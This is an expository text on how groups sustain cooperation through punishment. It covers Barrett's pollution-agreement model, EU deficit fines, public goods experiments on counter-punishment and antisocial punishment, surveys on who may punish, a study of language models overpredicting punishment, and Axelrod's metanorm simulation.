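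Each of N countries cuts its pollution by some amount q, and Q is the total cut. Apart from a constant, a country's net benefit is

b × (aQ − Q²/2)/N − d × q.

All countries share the benefit of the total cut, Q, equally, but each pays d for every unit it cuts itself. Further cuts bring no more benefit once Q reaches a, and b sets the scale of the benefits.

In a closely related version, the threat to stop cooperating for good would sustain full cooperation among any number of countries if δ is at least 1/2, as in the four-member game. But all of them would want to renegotiate after a violation. When Barrett requires that the punishing countries do at least as well as under full cooperation, and the players are very patient, N can be no larger than the smaller of

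ab/d − 1 and 2ab/(3d) − 1/3.

With a = 100 and b = 1, the limits are as follows:

| Cost of cutting one unit (d) | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation | Relative gain from cooperation, for a given number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 102 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 88 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 67 | 0.49 |

The limit on credible punishment is lowest where cooperation would achieve most. According to the FAO text, when many countries share a problem, each causes only a small part of it, so the others can credibly threaten only small punishments.

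The formula applies only to full cooperation. A hundred countries facing the costs in the last row might still agree on smaller cuts, but the model does not predict what they would do. In the model, countries can also punish only by changing how much pollution they cut. More countries might be able to cooperate fully if a violator had to pay the others, as in the four-member game. The limit also varies widely with the problem. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that three countries can be too many for some problems, while even 200 is a small number for others.

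### The European Union's deficit rules

The European Union can fine its members for excessive government deficits, which they have agreed to avoid. The reference value is 3 percent of GDP. Under the treaty in the early 2000s, the Council, in which ministers from the member states vote, would declare a member's deficit excessive and recommend a correction. If the member did not respond, the Council could give it formal notice to act. If the member ignored the notice, the Council could demand a deposit or impose a fine.

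The Council could give notice or impose a fine only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended it and two thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the member concerned, were in favour. In 1997, the heads of government invited the Council "always to impose sanctions" on euro members that failed to take the necessary steps, but the treaty still used the word "may", which left the decision to the Council.

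*Commission v Council* (2004), a European Court of Justice judgment, recounts how the EU responded in 2003 when two large members, France and Germany, broke its deficit rule. In June, the Council told France to end its excessive deficit by 2004. In October, the Commission concluded that France had taken no effective action and recommended giving it notice to correct the deficit by 2005. In November, the Commission recommended the same for Germany, whose measures had seemed adequate in May.

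On 25 November, the Council voted on both cases, and neither recommendation won the required majority. The rules barred each country only from voting on its own case, so France and Germany voted on each other's. The ministers then adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold. They cited the measures each country had already taken and its public commitment to bring the deficit below 3 percent by 2005. They said they would be ready to give notice if either country broke its commitment. No fine was due yet, but the Council could not impose one without first giving notice.

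The Commission sued the Council. In *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the European Court of Justice dismissed as inadmissible the complaint that the Council had failed to give notice, but it annulled the Council's conclusions that had put the procedures on hold and changed the earlier recommendations. So the Council could let a case stall for lack of votes, but it could not replace the official procedure with a deal of its own. Daniel Gros, who directed the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told VOA that the Council still had the last word on fines. King (2004) reported in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* that the day after the ruling, the Commission decided to make no new recommendations on the two countries until the autumn.

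In 2011, Regulation 1173/2011 made it harder for euro members to protect one another from fines. A fine the Commission recommends now stands unless a qualified majority of the Council votes to reject it. Previously, governments that wanted to spare a violator only had to keep a vote for the fine from passing. The regulation set the fine at 0.2 percent of the member's GDP for the previous year, but let the Commission recommend reducing or cancelling it because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the member.

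On 12 July 2016, the Council found that neither Spain nor Portugal had taken effective action on its deficit. This obliged the Commission to propose a fine, according to the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016). But the Commission recommended cancelling the fine for both countries, and the Council agreed in August. The new voting rule made no difference, because nobody was trying to impose a fine against the majority's wishes.

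The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) gives the reasons in Portugal's case. The fine would have been 358.7 million euros. The Council first considered whether exceptional circumstances excused the deficit and decided that they did not, since Portugal's economy had been recovering since 2013 and no unusual outside event had upset its budget. It then turned to the reasons in Portugal's own request:

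| Portugal's argument | The Council's response |
|---|---|
| It had already made large budget cuts and reforms | Accepted: the deficit, leaving out one-off items, fell by more than 5 percent of GDP between 2010 and 2014, though progress then stalled |
| It would correct the deficit in 2016 and tighten its budget further in 2017 | Accepted, although Portugal had yet to specify the measures for 2017 |
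| A fine would make its budget targets harder to meet | Rejected: the fine was small enough to be compatible with them |
| The United Kingdom's vote to leave the EU had made the times too uncertain | Acknowledged, but not among the grounds for the final decision |

The Council cancelled the fine because of past effort and new promises, after ruling out hardship. It also cancelled Spain's fine, although it had found in July that Spain had relaxed its budget policy in 2015.

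Portugal's fine lacked both of the things that made the 15-token payment credible. Even if the other 18 euro members had shared the fine equally, each would have received only about 20 million euros, a trivial sum for most governments and hardly worth a quarrel with a neighbour. They also had no way to shut Portugal out of the euro until it paid.

A 2024 reform introduced smaller fines of up to 0.05 percent of GDP, which a member must pay every six months until it takes effective action. Governments may find a small fine easier to impose, but it also gives the offender less reason to comply.

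### When mercy is worth its price

Each waiver makes the next threat less believable. In the four-member game, where breaking the rule gains 12 tokens, a threatened payment of 15 deters even a perfectly patient violator only if he thinks the group will collect it more than 80 percent of the time. With a payment of 30 tokens, the threshold falls to 40 percent, so a group that expects to be lenient fairly often needs a larger penalty.

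The best argument for waiving a sanction is that the group may be wrong about the violation. Suppose the members threaten to stop contributing for good after any violation, and in 5 percent of rounds they mistake an honest contribution for cheating. If they always carry out the threat, cooperation has only a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 rounds. Mistakes matter much less when the sanction is a payment. It is still unfair to a member fined by mistake, but it moves 15 tokens from that member to the others and leaves the group's total at 128.

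Hardship is also a good reason to waive a penalty, because a penalty cannot deter a member from something he could not avoid. Waivers do little to weaken deterrence if the group defines the exceptions in advance and checks whether they apply, as the Council did with Portugal's growth figures.

A group may also waive a penalty to keep a member who would otherwise leave. In the four-member game, with the pot still multiplied by 1.6, membership is worth 12 tokens a round to the violator. With three rounds left, he would pay at most 36 tokens to return, and with one round left, at most 12. If the group demands more, it loses both the payment and the member. But a member who knows the others need him can threaten to leave whenever they try to punish him, so waiving penalties for this reason benefits the members who are hardest to discipline.

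Promises to do better are the weakest of these reasons for a waiver, because any violator can make them. The Council had some reason to believe Portugal's promises, because the country's deficit had fallen so far. But if past effort and a new plan are enough, most governments can expect a waiver at least once. It is hard to measure how much deterrence the EU lost in 2003 and 2016, because deficits also depend on recessions and elections.

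A group can make its threats more believable by making sanctions harder to waive. Farrell and Maskin mention models by de Marzo and Asheim in which any player can insist on returning to the original agreement, so that even a punishment that hurts everyone can remain credible. A group could give every member a veto over waivers, or make the sanction automatic, as software agents might. But a single stubborn member or a badly written program could then force the group to punish someone it knows is innocent.

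## Fear of retaliation and rules about who may punish

In the examples so far, punishing has cost a member only the tokens she chose to spend. Outside the laboratory, the person she punishes may retaliate, and bystanders may think she had no right to punish him. Either possibility may deter a member who would gladly spend 5 tokens to see a rule-breaker punished, and making punishment cheaper may not change her mind.

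### When the target can hit back

Counter-punishment means punishing someone in return for having been punished by them. Even a small risk of it can outweigh the punisher's gain. Suppose a contributor spends 5 tokens to remove 15 from a free rider and gains 8 when he contributes again, a profit of 3. If he has a one-in-five chance of taking 15 tokens from her in return, she loses 3 tokens on average, which cancels her profit. She then has no selfish reason to punish, even if she is the only one who can.

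Fehr and Gächter prevented this kind of revenge by never telling members who had punished them. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, removed this protection in an experiment with students at Royal Holloway, University of London. He kept the groups of four, the 20 tokens, the return of 0.4 and the rising price of punishment points. After the punishment stage, members saw how many points each of the others had assigned to them, and could then assign points only to those who had punished them. Without this limit, members might have saved their punishment of free riders for the end of the round, when nobody could respond.

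In the reshuffled groups, members punished one another on 136 of 1,080 possible occasions, and the targets retaliated a quarter of the time. In 55 percent of these retaliations, the targets assigned as many points as they had received, and in 13 percent they assigned more.

In the three reshuffled sessions, members contributed an average of 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 tokens when nobody could punish, and 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8 when they could punish and hit back. Nikiforakis gives the overall averages as 3.59 and 3.77, an increase of 5 percent, but the second figure does not fit the three sessions, which average 5.0. That average would make the gain 1.4 tokens. This is still small compared with the 7.8 tokens that punishment without the risk of revenge had added in Zurich and the 3.5 it added in a comparison session at Royal Holloway. In the final round with counter-punishment, the most common contribution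 was zero and nobody gave more than 10 tokens.

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) reports that cooperation broke down when players could retaliate against those who punished them, and that groups earned less than they did without any punishment. Nikiforakis attributes the breakdown to cooperators becoming less willing to punish free riders.

A second punishment stage can also serve better purposes than revenge. Members can use it, for example, against someone who has punished a cooperator. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated these uses by varying what members knew. They put 120 students in Rennes into fixed groups of four for 20 rounds, with the same tokens and returns. Each of the five versions had six groups:

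| Punishment stages per round | What members knew about earlier punishments in that round | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 15.5 |
| Two | Only who had punished them | 7.2 |
| Two | Who had punished whom, except who had punished them | 16.2 |
| Two | Who had punished whom | 10.6 |
| Five | Who had punished whom | 9.9 |

Contributions fell by more than half when members knew only who had punished them, which they could use only for revenge. When members could only guess who had punished them, contributions were about as high as with a single punishment stage. With full information, contributions were in between, but the difference from the single-stage groups was only borderline significant, and the averages of the six groups ranged from 3.4 to 16.5 tokens.

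Members also punished less when their targets could punish them in return. Each member assigned an average of 1.5 punishment points a round when there was one punishment stage, but only 1.0 to 1.1 in total when there were two. In the groups where members knew only who had punished them, those who had punished more than average reduced their punishment in the next round by about half a point for every point they received in return.

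Members of these groups earned 19.9 tokens a round, about what they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Groups that cannot punish usually earn more than that. Members of Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups contributed 7.5 tokens on average without punishment, so they earned an average of 24.5 tokens a round.

### Feuds

With five punishment stages in every round, members could retaliate against those who punished them, who could then retaliate in turn. Each member assigned an average of 4.1 punishment points a round, so the typical member lost about 41 percent of what she had earned before the punishing began, plus what she spent punishing others. Average earnings were below zero in the early rounds and never reached 20. Members saved an average of 1.6 of their points for the last stage, apparently because nobody could retaliate after it.

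Denant-Boemont and his colleagues recount one such feud. Players A and C contributed 12 tokens each, B contributed 8 and D nothing. A then assigned 5 punishment points to D, who assigned 1 to A. A responded with 3 more, D with 2, and A with another 2. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings, so A's ten points removed all of D's 32.8 tokens. D's three points cost A 6.2 of her 20.8 tokens, and she spent another 15 on punishing. Both finished the round below zero, even if nobody else punished them.

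The danger of a long feud can also make members punish less often, or more severely when they do, according to the review of later experiments in Kamei and Putterman's *In Broad Daylight*. Members who punish severely may be trying to end the matter at once. Kamei and Putterman trace the worry about feuds to John Locke, who used it in 1689 to argue that governments, not individual citizens, should punish.

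A punished free rider may retaliate out of anger, even when he gains nothing by it because he will never meet the group again. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005) found that anger makes people punish free riders and also makes the punished free riders retaliate. Punishment worked when the free riders also felt guilty, because guilt weakened their desire for revenge and led them to cooperate more later. Punishing a free rider is therefore riskier when he thinks he did nothing wrong.

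### Punishing the people who contribute

Group members sometimes punish contributors who have never punished anyone. Fehr and Gächter found this in Zurich, where it was too rare to do much harm. It is much more common in some other places.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a public goods game with punishment in 16 cities around the world and published the results in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). People in some cities punished almost only low contributors, while people in others punished high contributors about as much. Strimling and Eriksson point out in *Regulating the regulation* (2014) that in places with a lot of this antisocial punishment, contributions tended to be no higher than without punishment, and the groups earned less. Kamei and Putterman note that results from western European and American universities were a poor guide to how some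 groups in eastern and southeastern Europe and the Middle East behaved.

Herrmann and his colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people disapproved less of things like tax evasion and fare dodging. This is a correlation across 16 groups of participants, so it cannot show that weak institutions cause people to punish cooperators.

Researchers do not all count the same acts as punishment of cooperators. Fu and Putterman (2025), in *When is punishment harmful to cooperation?*, discuss two labels, "antisocial" and "perverse", whose definitions only partly overlap. Antisocial punishment is defined by how the target's contribution compares with the punisher's, while perverse punishment is usually punishment of someone who contributed a lot by the group's standards. Suppose the average contribution is 12. If a member who gave 5 punishes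 one who gave 8, the punishment is antisocial but not perverse. If a member who gave 20 punishes one who gave 16, it is perverse but not antisocial, and the punisher may have wanted everyone to give the maximum.

One motive for punishing contributors is revenge, which a free rider may seek without knowing who punished him. After losing tokens in one round, he may suspect the most generous member and punish her in the next. A punished low contributor who assumed that his punisher had contributed more than he had would be right about 90 percent of the time where cooperation was high and 75 percent of the time where it was lower, according to the *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*. But two or three members may have contributed more than the free rider, so he can still punish someone who never punished him. Hiding the names of punishers therefore makes revenge less accurate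 but does not prevent it.

### When cooperation survives counter-punishment

Despite these results, peer punishment may work even when punishers are not anonymous. In *Punishment Can Support Cooperation Even When Punishable*, Fu, Ji and colleagues (2017) compared groups without punishment, groups with a single punishment stage, and groups whose members could also punish others for having punished or for having failed to punish. Cooperation improved as much in the third kind of group as in the second, and the risk of being punished for punishing was not a major deterrent.

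Kamei and Putterman looked for the conditions that make the difference. They ran eight versions of the game with groups of four that stayed together for 15 rounds, at the usual rate of three for one. In two versions, members could not tell who had punished whom. The other six differed in four ways:

- whether members saw all punishments or only those aimed at themselves, and whether they could respond to all of them;
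- whether each member kept the same identification number from round to round;
- whether there was a separate stage for responding to punishments;
- whether the screen reminded members of what the others had done in the past.

Only one of the six versions did worse than its comparison group. In that version, members saw only who had punished them in the current round and could respond only to those people. Identification numbers changed every round, and there was a separate stage for retaliation. This version closely resembles both Nikiforakis's design and the version in Rennes where contributions fell by half.

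At the other extreme, members saw every punishment, could punish anyone, kept the same identifying numbers and saw reminders of past behaviour. They also had a separate stage for responding to punishments. Contributions and earnings were significantly higher than in the comparison group. One likely reason is that two other members could see and punish anyone who punished a cooperator or took revenge for a deserved punishment.

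Full information alone may not be enough, however. The groups in Rennes whose members saw every punishment still contributed less than groups with a single punishment stage. But they received new labels every round, so nobody could remember a particular person as vengeful or fair. Kamei and Putterman also allowed at most two punishment stages per round of contributions. They argue that people in a workplace keep working while they snub or criticise one another, so an offender can show that he has improved before the quarrel resumes. He cannot do this in a game where contributions pause for five rounds of punishment.

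*Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* reports an experiment in which members kept fixed identities and could punish those who had punished them. Contributions and earnings were higher whenever members could communicate, and the option to retaliate did not seem to reduce cooperation.

The danger of revenge depends heavily on who sees the punishment. A small team whose members stay together and know each other's history can often tolerate this danger. Someone who confronts a stranger on a train has no colleagues who will remember what happened, and may learn only afterwards how angry the stranger is.

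### Rules about who may punish

People may also decline to punish because they think it isn't their place. Pontus Strimling and Kimmo Eriksson argue that everyday rules about punishment mostly limit who may punish and how severely. The second-order free-rider argument would instead lead one to expect rules that oblige members to punish.

Rules about how to respond to a violation are called metanorms. A prescriptive metanorm requires someone to punish, and a restrictive one forbids someone to punish, or to punish too harshly. Strimling and Eriksson think that groups need restrictive metanorms more. Many people in experiments punish without being obliged to, so there is less need to compel them, while unrestricted punishment can waste resources, hit the wrong person or drive away someone the group would like to keep. Bystanders also have reason to doubt that an angry volunteer has weighed the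 evidence. In several experiments they cite, groups used punishment more efficiently when only one member was allowed to punish, or when each member could punish only one other.

Four surveys of users of an online job site examined what people think about ordinary annoyances outside the laboratory. In the first, 528 people from six regions of the world read about a child who eats the sweets meant for two families, a nurse who arrives very late and a student who leaves a mess in a shared flat. They rated how appropriate it would be for different people to reprimand the offender, from −2 (highly inappropriate) to 2 (highly appropriate).

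The respondents approved of a reprimand from the child's parent, the head nurse or the flatmate, with an average rating of 1.18. They disapproved of one from the other family's parents, another nurse with a prestigious degree or a visitor to the flat, with an average rating of −0.68. The pattern held in every region. Being harmed by the offence did not by itself give someone the right to punish it, since respondents disapproved of the other nurse's reprimand even though the lateness had made the other nurses work harder.

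The second survey asked 50 Americans and 50 Indians how a parent, head nurse or flatmate should react. Explaining to the offender what he or she had done wrong was the only reaction that improved respondents' opinion of this person. Yelling made little difference. Doing nothing lowered their opinion, but slapping the offender or beating him with a stick lowered it more. So a particular person does have a duty to punish, but only up to a limit.

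In the third survey, everyone involved had the same standing, as in most public goods games. One person let the offence go and another yelled at the offender. The 200 respondents preferred to spend time with the person who let it go, and thought this person was more trustworthy and considerate. They thought the one who yelled was more likely to be angry, punish unfairly and spoil the mood in the group.

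Survey respondents judged a person who yelled at a rule-breaker in much the same way as a player in a laboratory game who paid to reduce a selfish player's earnings, though they might have been more sympathetic to someone who spoke calmly. In three of the real-money experiments that Strimling and Eriksson review, participants also rewarded punishers less and punished them more than non-punishers, although the differences were not always significant.

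People object less to punishment when the group acts together. The fourth survey described a group that made a habitual latecomer buy everyone coffee. In one version, the group decided that lateness was unacceptable, chose the penalty and collected it. In the others, one member took over one or more of these steps on his own initiative. American, Indian and Swedish respondents found his behaviour more acceptable the more steps he left to the group, and tended to disapprove when he did everything himself.

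These surveys covered only a few minor offences, and people may feel differently about theft or violence. Strimling and Eriksson concede that an obligation to punish may exist among equals in situations they did not test. They can still explain why contributors so often do not punish, since a member who holds back may be following a rule that the others share, and they may think better of her for it.

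### How far the rules differ between countries

In *Cultural Universals and Cultural Differences in Meta-Norms about Peer Punishment* (2017), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues tested two of these findings on students in eight countries. The students watched animations in which one figure took too much from a shared resource, and either a single peer or the whole group punished that figure. In every country, they judged punishment by the whole group more appropriate.

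Dislike of individual punishers was less universal. Students in three Western countries and Japan viewed punishers more negatively than non-punishers, while those in Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and China were more neutral. But a neutral view of punishers does not imply an obligation to punish.

Eriksson and colleagues later surveyed people in 57 societies about how appropriate it was to confront, avoid or gossip about someone who had violated a norm (*Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, 2021). In every society, people considered these responses more appropriate when they judged the violation to be worse. In societies where people considered physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate, they tended to consider gossip more appropriate. An outsider who sees no confrontation might therefore miss that people are punishing the violator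 through gossip.

### What people expect of friends, acquaintances and strangers

The relationship between the observer and the violator also matters. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected judgments about this in the NormReact dataset. They took 450 everyday violations, such as someone wearing a friend's underwear or a coworker taking credit for another person's work, from an existing collection of social situations and wrote a male and a female version of each.

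Each of the 871 raters judged three situations. They considered 78 percent of the situations socially inappropriate and 73 percent morally wrong. They also said how the violator and the observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. The observers' possible responses were doing nothing, gossip, verbal confrontation, physical confrontation, informing an authority, avoiding the violator, praise and celebration. The observers were family members and close friends (strong ties), coworkers, acquaintances and distant friends (weak ties), or strangers.

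| Expected response | Strong ties | Weak ties | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Confront the violator, verbally or physically | 35% | 12.5% | 8% |

Raters expected strangers to care about the violation, even though they expected them to be the least likely to act on their hostility. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 65 percent of the emotions raters expected from strangers, compared with 47 percent for close ties. The sex of the violator made no clear difference.

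Rai and colleagues explain the pattern by standing, the right to intervene that a relationship gives someone. A sister may tell her brother that he has behaved badly, but the same remark from a stranger could itself be rude. Strangers might also do nothing because they are afraid or hope that someone else will step in. These reasons are less likely to be the whole explanation, because the raters also favoured restraint when asked what observers *should* do. If they had thought that strangers were merely timid, they might have said that strangers would do nothing but ought to speak up.

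Gossip was a striking exception to the match between "would" and "should". The raters expected people to gossip about violators but did not think they should. Gossip warns others and takes little effort, so a group may rely on it while its members disapprove of it.

The raters based these expectations about American society on short written descriptions, not on violations they had watched. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how readily others enforce norms, so real observers may do nothing even more often than the raters expected.

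### Language models expect more punishment

Rai and colleagues put the same questions to six large language models. Three were proprietary (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-4.5-Opus), and three were smaller models that anyone can download (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-4-Scout-17B and Gemma-3-12B). They were the latest in their families at the time, although some developers have since released newer ones.

The models often predicted punishment, particularly gossip and verbal confrontation, where people expected inaction. The downloadable models overestimated gossip among weak ties by up to 66 percent. The proprietary models and GPT-OSS-20B did predict inaction more often when the observer was a stranger. But when asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models' answers tended to shift from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

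To score the models, the researchers reduced each answer to either punishing or not punishing. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the cases in which people expected punishment and rarely predicts punishment in other cases. For predictions of what observers would do, the average score fell from about 0.8 for strong ties to 0.7 for weak ties and 0.48 for strangers. Elsewhere, the paper gives lower averages for strong and weak ties (0.69 and 0.56), but both sets of scores decline with social distance. The models scored even lower on what observers should do.

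Models with similar scores can make opposite mistakes. When the observers were strangers, Llama-4-Scout-17B predicted 96 percent of the reactions that people expected, but only 69 percent of its predictions were correct. Claude-4.5-Opus was more cautious. It predicted 73 percent of the expected reactions, and 80 percent of its predictions were correct. If software used these predictions to decide when to intervene, it would step in too often with the first model and miss more cases with the second.

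When the observer was close to the violator, such as a parent embarrassed by a child's behaviour, raters expected shame or guilt in about 19 percent of cases, while the models predicted it in 4 to 11 percent. Some models also predicted that even moderate anger would almost certainly lead to punishment, whereas the raters expected the likelihood to rise gradually with anger. Observers who feel partly responsible may try to repair the damage or speak to the violator in private, so a simulated society without them would be harsher than a real one.

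Rai and colleagues suggest that the training texts contain more outrage than everyday restraint, and that later training may reward decisive answers. They did not test either explanation or vary the wording of the questions. They also compared two sets of predictions, so the study does not show how the models would behave if they could punish someone themselves.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

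In a field experiment published in 2012, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had actors break two norms at the main metro station in Athens. Some dropped litter, and others stood on the side of the escalator used for walking. Most passengers did not object. Littering drew fewer objections than blocking the escalator, even though the norm against littering was better known. Someone who blocks an escalator is in a particular person's way, and that person has an obvious reason to speak up, whereas litter affects everyone.

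In *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (2014), Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach then compared two ways of punishing a litterer. Bystanders could confront him or refuse to assist him when he needed help shortly afterwards. They used both punishments, but confronted him less often when they could also withhold help. Refusing help is safer because the litterer may not realise it is a punishment. Kamei and Putterman report that fear of counter-punishment deterred people from punishing in both the 2012 and 2014 experiments.

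*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field* (2016), by the same three economists, varied the severity of the violation. In the laboratory, people punish larger shortfalls in contributions more heavily. In the field, bystanders were no more likely to confront the violator or withhold help when the violation was worse, but they worried more about retaliation. Someone who flagrantly breaks a rule may seem more willing to start a fight, so the risk of confronting him rises with the harm he does. In a public goods game, the experimenter sets the price of punishment, which does not depend on how intimidating the free rider looks.

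The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in *Reciprocity: Weak or strong?* (2012) that experiments show people will pay to punish, but not that such punishment sustains cooperation in ordinary life. He found little evidence in anthropology or history that individuals regularly make serious sacrifices to punish rule-breakers on behalf of their group. Small societies without courts rely mainly on ridicule, gossip and avoidance, which require little sacrifice. When they use harsher penalties, they usually agree on them first, so that no single person has to bear the burden or face the revenge. Strimling and Eriksson note that their respondents' preference for collective punishment fits this account.

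Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr replied in a comment published with Guala's article that costly punishment is rare because potential violators know that many people are willing to punish, and so they behave. Something like this happened in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, where most members contributed everything by the end, leaving little to punish. Gintis and Fehr's reply explains why violations are rare, but not why most bystanders do nothing when an actor drops litter in front of them.

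Gintis and Fehr also argued that coordinated punishment still depends on people who are motivated to join in. Fieldwork in Kenya supports this. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (2011) found that the Turkana, who herd livestock and have no central authority, punish men who desert or show cowardice in cattle raids. The community decides on the penalty, and the offender's age-mates may beat him. Someone still has to do the beating, but he has everyone's approval and little reason to fear revenge, unlike a passenger who confronts a stranger at a station.

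## Metanorms and the punishment of members who do not punish

A Turkana man who beats a deserter has the group's approval, but approval alone does not oblige anyone to do the beating. A group could create an obligation by also punishing members who fail to punish. The second-order free-rider argument assumes that members can leave the work to others without penalty, which would then no longer be true. Punishing members who fail to punish is a form of higher-order punishment, which means punishing people for how they punished or for not having punished.

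In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to test whether a rule could be sustained by a metanorm, which requires members to punish those who do not punish rule-breakers.

### Axelrod's norms game

Twenty simulated agents each have two traits. Boldness is an agent's readiness to break the rule, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a violation it sees. The program picks each trait's starting value at random from eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1).

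Each agent in turn gets an opportunity to break the rule, or defect. For each opportunity, the program draws a number S between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any given other agent will see the defection. The agent knows S and defects if its boldness is greater than S. Bolder agents will therefore defect at a higher risk of being seen.

| What happens | Effect on payoffs |
|---|---|
| An agent defects | It gains 3, and each of the other 19 loses 1 |
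| An agent punishes a defector | The defector loses 9, and the punisher loses 2 |
| An agent does not defect | Nobody gains or loses anything |

Each agent has one opportunity per round, and a generation lasts four rounds. Agents whose total payoff is at least one standard deviation above the average then get two copies in the next generation, those at least one standard deviation below it get none, and the rest get one each. The population stays at 20. On average, a little more than one mutation per generation changes an agent's trait during copying. One can think of the copying as people imitating whoever is doing well.

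Let V be the average vengefulness of the other agents. Each of the 19 others sees a defection with probability S and then punishes it with probability V, so a defector expects to lose

19 × S × V × 9 = 171 × S × V.

A defector gains 3, so defecting results in a net loss once S × V exceeds 3/171, or about 0.018. If S is 0.5, an average vengefulness (V) of 0.04 is enough, so even a mildly vengeful population can deter most violations.

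But nothing rewards vengefulness. A punisher loses 2 each time, while everyone benefits if defections become rarer. Selection depends on relative scores, so a punisher gains on the defector, who loses 9, but falls behind the 18 agents who took no part. If she punishes five defectors in a round, she loses 10 while each of them loses only 9 to her. Vengefulness therefore declines, and once it is low enough, bold agents do best and the norm collapses.

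Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. The runs ended in three very different ways, but he concluded that in the long term the population would mostly be very bold and hardly vengeful. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had expected.

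### Adding the metanorm

In a second version, agents can also punish an agent that saw a defection but did not punish it. The punisher again loses 2 points and the target loses 9. Each of the 18 agents other than the defector and the non-punisher notices this failure to punish with the same probability S. An agent's vengefulness now determines how often it punishes non-punishers as well as defectors.

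An agent that lets a defection pass therefore expects to lose

18 × S × V × 9 = 162 × S × V.

Punishing the defector would have reduced the agent's payoff by 2, so punishing is the better choice once S × V exceeds 2/162, or about 0.012. This threshold is lower than the 0.018 needed to deter the defector, so any level of vengefulness that makes a particular defection unprofitable also makes ignoring it worse than punishing it.

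The calculation leaves out the losses a vengeful agent takes when it punishes non-punishers, who are numerous when few agents are vengeful. Suppose S is 0.5 and V is only 0.1. For each defection by another agent, an agent that always punishes avoids an average loss of 4.05. But it loses an average of 1 by punishing the defector and 8.1 by punishing non-punishers. At this value of S, an agent gains from full vengefulness only if the others' vengefulness averages more than about 0.2. A population with random traits starts with an average of around 0.5, so initial conditions usually favor the metanorm.

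The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs. He concluded that the metanorm can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

### Longer runs and other settings

Galan and Izquierdo also found the norm in place after 100 generations in almost all of their 1,000 runs with the metanorm. As the runs continued, however, it usually collapsed. They also changed the settings one at a time, with these results:

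| Setting | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's values, up to a million generations | Took hold at first, then usually collapsed |
| One tenth as many mutations | Collapsed much sooner, and recovered less often |
| Punishing a non-punisher costs 0.2 and removes 0.9 | Collapsed quickly |
| The program picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher payoff | Collapsed quickly in nearly all runs |
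| Defecting gains 10 instead of 3 | Survived in almost all runs |

Under Axelrod's own values, the norm's success starts its collapse. When everyone always punishes, an agent gets ahead of the others by defecting only if S is below 4/169, or about 0.024. The few remaining defections are therefore rarely seen, and other agents rarely see who ignored them. If S is 0.01, an agent that ignores a defection expects to lose 1.62 even if all the others are fully vengeful, whereas it would lose 2 by punishing. Forgiving agents therefore do better, and vengefulness starts to fall.

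Often there are no defections at all, because boldness in the simulation can be 0 or 1/7 but nothing in between. All agents then have the same payoff whether they are vengeful or not, so the program copies them at random. Vengefulness can drift a long way down before a mutation produces a bold agent, and by then the others may no longer punish enough to stop it. Frequent mutations prevent this by producing bold agents before vengefulness has fallen far, which is why the norm collapsed sooner when mutations were rare.

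The drift depends partly on how agents are selected when all payoffs are equal, which Axelrod's description left ambiguous. In that case, Galan and Izquierdo copied every agent twice and deleted half of the copies at random, and they warn that another choice could change the long-run results considerably.

The norm's collapse under milder punishment of non-punishers is more damaging to the metanorm as an explanation of human behaviour. In Axelrod's version, an agent can gain 3 from defecting once in a round, but it can lose up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish. People may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but they seldom grumble at those who stayed silent. When the penalties for failing to punish are a tenth as large, an agent gains from punishing a defector only if S × V exceeds 0.12, and the norm does not last even in the short run.

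The metanorm keeps working when the temptation to defect is larger, which looks paradoxical. If agents gain 10 by defecting, they go on defecting at somewhat higher values of S, so others see more of the defections and notice who ignored them. This suggests that people may keep enforcing a rule that others are often tempted to break, but may stop enforcing one that nobody tests.

How much the long runs matter depends on how much time a generation represents, which the model does not specify. If a generation is a year, a norm that survives 100 generations has lasted longer than most organisations. The long runs are evidence against the claim that a metanorm can protect a norm indefinitely, but a metanorm could still delay the collapse.

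### Who punishes those who spare the non-punishers?

Axelrod's agents cannot punish defectors without also punishing non-punishers, because one trait governs both. An agent with separate traits could punish defectors, and so avoid being punished itself, without losing anything by punishing non-punishers. Galan and Izquierdo think that such agents would do better than fully vengeful ones and that the norm would therefore be unlikely to last. *The evolution of metanorms*, which reports another replication, generally supports Axelrod's results but disputes that the two kinds of punishment have to be linked.

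If the willingness to punish rule-breakers is separate from the willingness to punish non-punishers, someone must also punish members who spare non-punishers, and someone must punish those who fail to do that. At every level, a member gains by leaving the punishing to others, so each new level seems only to move the free-rider problem up a level.

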